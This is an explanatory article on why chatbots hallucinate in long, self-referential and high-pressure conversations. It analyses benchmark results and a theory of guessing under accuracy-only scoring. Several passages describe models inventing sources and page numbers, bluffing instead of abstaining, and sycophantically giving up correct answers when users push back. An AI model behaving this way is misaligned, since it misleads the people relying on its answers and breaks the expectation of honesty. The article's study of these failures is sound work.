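# Why language models hallucinate in long, recursive and high-pressure conversations

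## How a chatbot reads a conversation, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they sometimes state false or unsupported things as confidently as they state true ones. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. One short question can be enough to produce them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

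Users often report that chatbots hallucinate more in long conversations. Some suspect the same of conversations in which people feed a chatbot its own writing, ask it how it works, or refuse to accept its answers. Experiments can test whether any of this raises the rate of hallucination, but they are hard to follow without knowing what input a model receives when it replies.

### One token at a time

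Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. No part of this loop checks the text against the world. Some products search the web, but they only add the results to the text. The model can't remove a token once it has been added, so it can only correct a mistake by writing more text after it.

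The process is visible when a developer writes the beginning of Claude's reply and lets the model continue it. *Using the Messages API*, part of the developer documentation from Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives an example. The user asks for the Latin for "ant" with three lettered options, the developer starts the reply with "The answer is (", and the model adds a single token, "C".

A conversation is the same process applied to a longer text. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". The model retains nothing from the previous turn (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), so the application sends the earlier messages again with the latest reply added. Both companies can now store the history for developers, but this changes little besides who keeps the transcript. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input at every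 turn.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) puts this in a line of notation. If *u*₁ is the user's first message, *a*₁ the model's first reply, and so on, then the context at turn *t*, meaning all the text the model reads before it answers, is

*C*ₜ = (*u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, …, *u*ₜ)

and the model draws its next reply *a*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on *C*ₜ. At turn 5 the context therefore holds five user messages and four of the model's own replies. Markers in the text separate the user's words from the model's, but no marker distinguishes a reply that rested on solid knowledge from one that was a guess. A guess in turn 1 is part of the evidence for turn 2.

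The model also has no separate record of what it wrote. Anthropic tells developers that they may insert "assistant" messages that Claude never produced. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier replies in a conversation with unrelated filler text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated the filler as its own and apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

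### The window, the training and the thinking

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others. Everything in the request counts towards the limit, including the developer's instructions, uploaded documents, search results and all past messages. When a conversation approaches the limit, some systems drop the oldest messages and others replace them with an automatic summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. In a very long conversation, the model may therefore be working from a summary of what the user said in the first hour, including any mistakes in that summary.

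Anything a model adds beyond the context comes from training. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text isn't labeled as true or false. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. A model that has learned how biographies are usually written can therefore complete "was born on" with a date that is correctly formatted but wrong.

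Developers then train the model further on human preferences. Usually, people see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which reply a person would prefer, and developers adjust the chat model so that its replies score higher on that prediction. This stage does much to turn a model that completes text into a usable assistant. But people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the training can also teach the model sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews earlier research that traces sycophancy partly to this preference.

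Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. This thinking is made of tokens, and the final answer depends on it. Models differ in whether they keep the thinking in the context for later turns. Anthropic's newer models keep it by default, while its older ones remove it. A false start in the thinking can therefore remain in the context for the rest of the conversation with some models but not others, so anyone comparing models over many turns needs to check this first.

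### Hallucination and its neighbours

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word "hallucination" from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, through summarisation, to its current loose use for almost any fluent falsehood. In one of their examples, a model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because the reply is true.

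Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify a reference world (the body of facts that settles what is true), the part of that world the model has access to, and a rule for which source to follow when sources conflict. A hallucination is then any claim in the output that is false in the reference world. This approach is useful and works very well for chess, where a program can check each claim against the board. It is harder to apply to a conversation about medicine or case law because, as Liu and colleagues concede, no complete reference world exists for these subjects.

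A definition based on support is easier to use for open-ended conversation. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as a hallucination if neither the model's knowledge nor the documents in its context support it. An invented article therefore counts even if nobody can prove that no such article exists. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a source, a quotation, an event or a software function. The honest alternative is abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it does not know.

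Under this definition, a false statement is not always a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When asked about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo, although the Paris games have since taken place. The answer is out of date but consistent with the model's training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a factual error, not a hallucination.

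Outsiders cannot look up what a model knows, so Fan and colleagues require citations and then check that each source exists and supports the claim. Conversations add a second difficulty. If a model invents an article in turn 1, the text it reads at turn 2 does, in a sense, support the article's existence. The definition of a hallucination therefore has to exclude the model's own unsupported replies from what counts as support, because otherwise a fabrication would stop being one as soon as the model repeated it.

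There is also some disagreement over whether bluffing counts as hallucination. Kalai and colleagues treat a confident guess by an uncertain model as the central case. Liu and colleagues classify such guesses separately, as errors of incentive, although their formal test uses only the claims in the output and would still flag them. Someone reading a transcript usually cannot tell a bluff from a mistaken belief, so it seems better to count both as hallucinations and leave the distinction to studies of the model's internals.

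Three other failures often go under the same name.

A reasoning error draws a wrong conclusion from correct facts. Suppose a user writes that notebooks cost £4 each and a pen costs £2, and asks for the price of three notebooks and a pen. If the model answers £16 instead of £14, it has got the sum wrong without inventing any facts. Fan and colleagues exclude such cases because they reflect a different ability. The distinction matters especially for long conversations because some of the best-known experiments on them score mathematics and code.

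Contradicting a supplied document is closer to hallucination. Suppose a user pastes in a notice saying that a museum will open at eleven this summer, and asks what opening time the notice gives. The model answers ten, the museum's usual opening time, which it learned in training. Bang and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination. In their terms, an extrinsic hallucination departs from the training data and is neither supported nor refuted by the context. Fan and colleagues object that a test of this sort partly measures whether a model follows the instruction to use only the document. That objection seems right here, since the model took its answer from its training instead of the notice. If it had answered half past nine, a time found in neither, it would have hallucinated as well as contradicted the notice.

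Capitulation is giving up a correct answer after the user objects. For example, a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user insists that it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) describes this as common behaviour. The final answer is false, as in a fabrication, but the first reply shows that the correct answer was available. A study that scores only the last reply therefore cannot distinguish capitulation from fabrication. Studies differ on how far a model has to yield. For false premises, *SPINE* (2026) counts a collapse only if the model asserts the premise as true in its own voice, so a polite remark that opinions differ would not count. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) warns that confusing answers that flip with answers that the model merely abandons can reverse the sign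 of a headline comparison.

### Four conditions that conversations mix together

When people say that a chatbot got worse as the conversation went on, at least four different things may have changed.

A chatbot may make more errors late in a conversation simply because the context has grown. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens rises, an effect it calls context rot. To isolate this effect, an experimenter has to keep the question and the relevant facts fixed while adding error-free text.

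The history may also contain mistakes. *Agentic Context Management* gives the example of a support agent that wrongly treats a customer's prepaid balance as zero, and does so again after the customer corrects it. This is context pollution, in which a model's earlier replies bias later ones towards a mistaken interpretation. Deleting all the model's replies removes the pollution, but it also removes drafts, decisions and results that later messages refer to. In the same example, deleting the replies leads the agent to recommend a restart it had already recommended.

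Huang and colleagues tried to separate these two conditions using real conversations. A second model, acting as judge, flagged 27 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for carrying forward a false fact from an earlier reply. The researchers replaced every earlier reply with random Wikipedia text of the same length, left the user's messages unchanged, and generated the flagged replies again. None of the 27 new replies had the problem. This is good evidence that the content of the history produced those errors. It is much weaker evidence that length is harmless, because the model was unlikely to repeat false facts that the replacement text did not contain, and some of the flagged replies might have lacked the error on a second attempt anyway.

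A third condition is output fed back as input. This happens mildly in every chat, since each reply joins the context, but a user or a program can also give the model its own text to work on, for example by asking it to summarise a passage, then summarise the summary, and so on for twenty rounds. The model may never receive new information from outside. People call this recursive prompting, but they also use that phrase for asking a model to attend to or describe its own processing, which is better called self-referential prompting. Either can occur without the other, since a model can rewrite its own paragraph on tidal power twenty times without mentioning itself, and a user can ask about its processing in the first message of a new chat. They also raise different problems of evidence, because a reader can check a paragraph on tidal power against a textbook but has no such reference for a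 model's account of its own workings.

Finally, the user may pressure the model by insisting, by appealing to authority or emotion, or by building a false premise into the question. *Not One Belief* points out that even a simple objection can combine a claim that the model is wrong with a particular alternative answer for it to adopt.

### A five-turn example

A hypothetical student is writing an essay on whether naps help people learn vocabulary. In turn 1 she asks for evidence, and the chatbot cites a nonexistent 2016 experiment by Verhoeven and Okada. In turn 2 she pastes in twelve pages of her draft for editing, and the chatbot adds the experiment to her bibliography. In turn 3 she asks for a paragraph on past research, and the chatbot writes that the experiment had 84 participants. In turn 4 she pastes that paragraph back and asks for a full page, and the chatbot adds that older learners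 benefited most. In turn 5 she writes that her supervisor clearly remembers a 30 per cent improvement and asks the chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot confirms the figure and supplies a page number.

By the last turn all four conditions are present. The context is long, it contains a fabricated source, the student has fed the chatbot its own paragraph, and she has brought in an authority along with a false premise. Any of these might have produced the page number. Possibly none of them did, since the chatbot invented the source in turn 1, before any of the conditions applied, and might have invented a page number then too if she had asked for one. The chatbot did not capitulate, because it had never given a correct answer that it could abandon. If it had admitted in turn 4 that it could find no such experiment, then withdrawn the admission in turn 5, that would have been capitulation, even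 if the final reply were word for word the same.

To find the cause, someone would have to rerun the conversation with one thing changed at a time: a real citation in turn 1, a shorter draft in turn 2, no pasted paragraph in turn 4, no supervisor in turn 5. Each version would need many runs, because the choice of tokens is partly random. A saved transcript records only one run of one version. Saved transcripts are also usually a biased sample, because people post the conversations that went wrong. Huang and colleagues quote a forum user who found that replies became "less precise, more repetitive, and sometimes subtly wrong" as a chat went on. That may well be accurate, but it is compatible with every explanation above. Even a complete transcript can differ from what the model read, because the application may have added instructions, dropped old messages or replaced them with a summary without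 showing the user.

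## Benchmarks that score whole conversations

A benchmark can avoid the bias in saved transcripts by generating its own conversations. Researchers choose the opening questions and a rule for what the user says next, put every model through the same procedure, and score all the conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong. *HALLUHARD*, the source of the support-based definition of hallucination above, works this way and tests for unsupported factual claims. Other multi-turn benchmarks measure whether a model completes a task, so a model can score poorly on them without inventing any facts.

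### How *HALLUHARD* works

Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Each conversation lasts three turns and starts with the model under test answering one of these questions. After each of the first two replies, a second language model, which plays the user, reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question. In legal conversations, its instructions are to build on the discussion and ask something specific about precedents, cases or principles. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations per model in each of law, research and medicine, but they scored all 200 in coding.

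Outside coding, models have to cite sources in the text. The legal prompt asks for a citation, including the relevant page, at the end of every sentence that relies on a legal authority. Few users ask for this much, and the request may lead a model to invent a page number when it would otherwise have given a vague but true answer. The rates below therefore don't carry over directly to casual use.

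An automatic judge checks the replies in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the factual claims from a reply, each with its citation. It skips sources that the reply merely lists, and it skips expressions of uncertainty.
2. The judge picks five of these claims at random, or takes all of them if there are fewer.
3. It searches the web for each cited source and retrieves the full text where it can, including PDFs.
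4. GPT-5-mini compares the claim with this evidence and gives two verdicts. The reference verdict covers whether the source exists and matches the details in the citation. The content verdict covers whether the source fully supports the claim.
5. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, a model that can run its own web searches decides.

A claim counts as hallucinated if either verdict is negative, and a negative reference verdict makes the content verdict negative too. The hallucination rate is

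*H* = (hallucinated claims ÷ extracted claims that the judge could verify) × 100%

A claim drops out of the calculation if, for example, the page holding the source won't load.

These rules are so strict that the judge rejected a real physics article because the citation gave its pages as 637–644 when the publisher's record gives 637–645. A claim also fails if the source supports only part of it. The same rate therefore includes invented court cases, slight overstatements and small errors in page numbers.

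Coding needs a different procedure because a reply may define a function in one place and use it in another. A web search for that function would find nothing, wrongly suggesting that the model had made it up. GPT-5-mini therefore reads the whole reply, with web search available, and looks for packages that don't exist, incorrect installation steps, and functions that don't exist or don't behave as the reply describes. Any one of these errors makes the whole reply count as a hallucination.

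### The reliability of automatic judges

To test the judge, two postgraduate students independently labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, which took about ten hours. Fan and colleagues then compared several automatic judges with the labels the students settled on together.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
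| *HALLUHARD*'s judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older checker that reads search snippets, with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge does very well on references but disagrees with the students on about one content claim in eight. The sample is also small, with ten replies and around 120 claims, so the 87.9% figure for content has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and probably more because claims from the same reply tend to resemble each other. A second check gave similar results. One person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content, although seeing a verdict first may make a reviewer more inclined to accept it.

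If the judge is too strict about as often as it is too lenient, its errors partly cancel in the final rates. Fan and colleagues found both kinds of error. In one case the judge required a book on motivation to contain the exact classroom prompts a reply had suggested. In another it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that was not in the cited opinion. If the judge erred more often in one direction, every model's rate would shift, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the rates themselves, and gaps of two or three points mean little. The largest differences in the results are far too big for judging errors to explain.

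The software company Vectara has run into the same difficulty with its leaderboard, which measures how often models add unsupported statements when they work from supplied documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how the company used its own detection model from 2023, found limitations in existing detectors, and built a new judge that uses a pool of hallucinations labelled by people. Vectara has also replaced its test documents, because the old set no longer separated the best models. A fall in a model family's hallucination rate between two versions of the leaderboard can therefore come from the new model, the new documents or the new judge.

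### What *HALLUHARD* found

The best setup was Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, and about 30% of its output still counted as hallucinated. Without search, the same model's rate was 60%.

| Setup | Average | Coding | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
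| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode and search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

The averages hide large differences between domains. Search greatly reduced Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in research and medicine, reduced it moderately in law, and raised it slightly in coding. It cut GPT-5.2's rate by more than 20 percentage points in research and medicine and by about 16 in coding, but did not reduce it in law. The averages also combine three rates per claim with one rate per reply, so they are not the share of either claims or replies that contain hallucinations.

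Most of the failures involve real sources. On research questions without search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims had a bad reference, while 83.9% failed on content. A claim with a bad reference automatically fails on content too, so about 45% of claims cited a real paper that did not fully support them. With search, bad references fell to 7.0% and content failures to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that training data often repeats papers' titles but rarely their detailed contents. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, which would have made it hard to check details even with search.

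Some of these misdescriptions are fabrications, in which the model attributes an invented finding to a real paper. Others only overstate what the paper says. The published rates don't separate the two.

Reasoning helped some models more than others. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting, but it cited more sources when it reasoned for longer (1,073 distinct references, up from 734), so its answers probably contained more false claims in total. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, had almost no effect.

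### Why rates rise by turn

The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to self-conditioning, in which models condition on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they measured the share of false references from the first turn of the research conversations that came up again later, which ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2.

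That is good evidence that false references can persist, but fairly weak evidence about the rise. Opus 4.5 gave 256 false references in the first turn and repeated ten of them. If it gave about as many in each later turn, those repeats would make up only 2% or so of the later total. The same rough calculation for GPT-5.2 gives 10%. Plain repetition is therefore too rare to account for much of the later error in most models. Earlier mistakes might still make a model more likely to produce new ones, but the count of repeats doesn't measure that. Some repeats may not depend on the conversation history either, because a model that associates a nonexistent paper with a topic could invent it in two separate chats.

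An alternative explanation is that the later questions are harder. The simulated user has instructions to be specific, so a conversation that starts with a general point of law may narrow to the reasoning in one minor judgment by turn 3. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented papers and artworks and others about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones, which gives this explanation some support. If follow-up questions move towards obscure facts, the hallucination rate should rise even in a model unaffected by its earlier replies.

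The question-based account also fits the fall in coding errors, and Fan and colleagues give that explanation themselves. Coding conversations often begin with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for error. The counting method may also contribute. A single mistake makes the whole coding reply count as wrong, and a reply that fixes one function probably contains fewer imports and function calls to get wrong.

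A direct test would ask the model the third question in a new chat, with just enough background for it to make sense. If the hallucination rate stayed as high, the question would be the cause. *HALLUHARD* changes the question and the history together, so its turn-by-turn figures fit either explanation or a mixture. On this evidence, harder questions seem at least as likely a cause as self-conditioning.

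### The same task, delivered in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, kept the task fixed and changed how the user delivered it. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One original is a word problem about how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then explains in separate messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

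The experiment compares three conditions. The model receives either the original instruction, all the pieces of that instruction at once as a bulleted list, or at most one piece per turn. The list is a control, because splitting an instruction also rewords it and might lose information. If the rewording caused the lower scores in the third condition, scores would fall with the list too.

Scores hardly fell when models received the pieces of the instruction together in a list, averaging 95.1% of those with the original instruction across 15 models and six kinds of task. When the pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell by 39% on average, even though the model could try again at each turn and the conversation ended as soon as it gave a correct answer. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 on writing database queries from the original instructions, 86.5 from the list and 46.0 in conversation. On arithmetic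 problems, its scores were 91.7, 89.7 and 70.7.

Length doesn't seem to be the main reason. Laban and colleagues also split 31 instructions into anything from two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and further splitting made little difference.

Another variation suggests that the model's earlier replies may lower its score. The user ended the usual conversation with a message that restated every piece. GPT-4o scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the restatement but below the 90.9 it scored when the same pieces arrived in the opening message of a new chat. The final message was complete, so the remaining gap must come from something earlier in the conversation, which could be the model's premature answers, the fragmentary messages or the extra text.

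Laban and colleagues attribute the failures partly to models answering too early. A model fills in missing details with guesses, proposes a full solution, and then relies too heavily on that solution when new details arrive. In the snowball problem, a model that knows only the rate and the target will answer three hours. When the user adds that snowballs melt, the correct answer becomes five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. A "lost" model sticks with three, or patches its old working and gets another wrong answer.

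The study also tries to say what kind of decline this is. The researchers ran every instruction ten times in each condition and computed three numbers from the scores:

- average performance, the mean score;
- aptitude, the 90th percentile of the scores, or roughly how well the model does on a good run;
- unreliability, the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between a good run and a bad one.

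Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112% when models received the task through a conversation instead of the original instruction. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but become erratic. Lowering the temperature to zero worked well for single messages but did not fix the erratic behavior in conversations.

The split between aptitude and unreliability deserves some caution because four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in eight runs out of ten and a model that solves it in two both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Aptitude on such tasks can't drop until a model fails nearly every time, so most of any decline will show up as unreliability. The fall in average performance is solid, but the claim that ability survives is partly a result of how the two measures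 are defined.

The benchmark also doesn't score fabrications separately, so it is hard to say how many of the failures are fabrications. A wrong sum or a faulty database query is usually a reasoning error, or a failure to use something the user said. The failure closest to a hallucination is the early guess about a missing detail, which becomes an unsupported statement presented as fact if the model treats it as something the user said. But the benchmark scores only the attempted solution. One of the six tasks, writing a summary with citations, is scored partly on whether the citations are right, and GPT-4.1's score on it fell from 26.5 to 13.3. That score also rewards coverage, so a summary can lose marks for leaving things out as well as for citing the wrong document. The study shows that models complete tasks less well when the instructions arrive in pieces, but not whether they also invent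 more facts.

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations are artificial. In the conversations they inspected, they found mistakes by the simulated user or the automatic scoring in fewer than 5%, and mistakes that disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%. The 15 models tested include two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which did no better than the rest. All 15 date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may well be different in current models.

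### What a hallucination rate counts

*HALLUHARD* counts claims in three of its four subjects and replies in the fourth, while other studies count whole conversations. Changing what is counted can affect a result more than changing the model does.

In a hypothetical ten-turn conversation about the history of a canal, a chatbot makes five checkable claims in each of eight replies and says it doesn't know in the other two. Three claims in turn 4 and one in turn 9 are hallucinations, and the rest are correct. The table also shows a second version, in which the chatbot guesses in those two replies instead of admitting it doesn't know, and gets three out of five claims wrong each time.

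| Way of counting | Chatbot declines twice | Chatbot guesses twice |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims, out of all claims | 4 of 40, 10% | 10 of 50, 20% |
| Replies with a hallucination, out of all replies | 2 of 10, 20% | 4 of 10, 40% |
| Replies with a hallucination, out of replies that attempt an answer | 2 of 8, 25% | 4 of 10, 40% |
| Replies with a hallucination, out of replies that are not fully correct | 2 of 4, 50% | 4 of 4, 100% |
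| Conversations with a hallucination | 1 of 1, 100% | 1 of 1, 100% |

All the figures in the middle column describe the same transcript. The measure in the last row can't distinguish an honest chatbot from one that bluffs, because a single hallucination anywhere in the transcript determines the result.

Counting by conversation also makes long conversations look worse, because they contain more replies that could go wrong. Suppose every reply has a 5% chance of containing a hallucination, regardless of what came before. A three-turn conversation has a 14% chance of containing at least one, and a ten-turn conversation has a 40% chance. A user may therefore be right that long chats nearly always go wrong somewhere, even if the model is as accurate at turn 10 as at turn 1. A benchmark can show that a model gets worse during a conversation only if it measures the hallucination rate per claim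 or per reply separately at each turn.

Accuracy scores also handle abstention poorly, because they count "I don't know" and a made-up answer as equally wrong. *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, separated the two in a test of memory across many chat sessions. The system tested, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, answered 24.9% of 500 questions correctly. Three people then labelled all the questions by type of error, with very high agreement. In some errors the model reported that it couldn't find the answer, while in others it made one up, even with the correct one already in its context. Better search through old conversations would help when the model can't find the answer, but wouldn't stop it from making one up. The system was weak overall, so its error rates are probably a poor guide to those of stronger systems.

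### The newest models

*HALLUHARD* tested models up to late 2025 and found that newer and larger ones hallucinated less. The average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for the full GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all with little or no reasoning. Models from 2026 may continue the trend, but a current leaderboard that includes them tests single questions rather than whole conversations.

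Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced this test to measure both what a model knows and whether it declines when it doesn't know. Wrong answers cost points and refusals cost nothing. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the leaderboard and updated it in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. The net score is positive if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The hallucination rate uses the same kind of denominator as the fourth row of the table above:

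hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon is next at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score at 54, compared with 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Fable 5.1.

These scores show how differently the models behave. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 must answer about 22% of the questions wrongly. It fails to give a complete and correct answer to 32%, and 22 out of 32 is a hallucination rate of roughly 70% on this formula. Gemini 4 Carbon works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong, and it declines the rest or gets them only partly right. Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the top three net scores, so it must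 get fewer than half the questions right, and its 4% rate comes from declining most of the others.

The 70% rate for Fable 5.1, the model that knows the most, applies only to the questions it fails to answer correctly. Out of all questions, it is wrong on about one in five. Someone who can check the answers might reasonably prefer it to Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who can't. Neither figure is comparable with the 30% for Opus 4.5 in *HALLUHARD*, which came from open-ended answers with citations and web search. Artificial Analysis poses each question on its own, so a model that declines to guess in this test could still guess at turn 10 of a conversation, after nine turns of its own text and with a user who wants an answer.

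## What theory predicts

Four explanations for hallucination recur in the research. Models guess when they lack knowledge, they imitate the preceding text, they lose track of relevant details as the text grows, and training on human preferences rewards them for agreeing. All four could be true at once, but they predict different results when someone lengthens a conversation, plants errors in it, or pushes back.

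### Guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and an experimenter can count those above a cutoff as valid. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also often write invalid statements, unless its probabilities poorly match the text it learned from.

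The proof divides all plausible statements into a valid set *V* and a set of errors *E*, and assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. Half the statements in the sorting test come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The cutoff is 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × err(sort) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err(sort) is the share of the test that it sorts wrongly. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the source.

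Suppose a model has to state a birthday that never appeared in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so every date is sorted as "invalid". That is correct for the 364 wrong dates and incorrect for the true date, which makes up half the test, so err(sort) is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model names a wrong date with probability 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

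A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, and the bound allows for this because a large δ lowers it. Suppose the source gives the date 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. A model that always says "I don't know" gives that reply a probability of 100% instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9 and the bound drops below zero. But pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff by a common factor would improve the model's predictions of its training text, which is what pretraining optimizes. A well-pretrained model therefore can't lower the bound by abstaining far more often than its source does.

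A second theorem connects the error rate to facts that appear only once in training. It covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Let *N* be the number of training examples and sr the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the data. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unlisted species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The third term takes 12 percentage points off the bound with a million examples, but only half a point with a billion.

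Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) support the link. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved its hallucination rate, as the δ term would allow.

The theorem explains invented citations less well. They are among the best-known hallucinations, even though most real references appear many times in training data because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. That may be right, but it is a different cause from rarity in the training data.

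Later training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use discourage this, because nearly all the influential ones score only accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, ranking by accuracy puts OpenAI's o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, since o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered only 20.8% wrongly because it declined to answer most of the rest.

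Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 70% sure:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
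|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 | "I don't know" |

In the top row, even a 1% chance of being right is worth a guess.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four frontier models with a safeguard that lets a model answer only if two separate attempts agree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and helped the other three models too. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. This is strong evidence that models guess too readily for the stakes they are told about, but weaker evidence that benchmarks made them that way, because nobody trained the same model under two scoring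 rules and compared the results.

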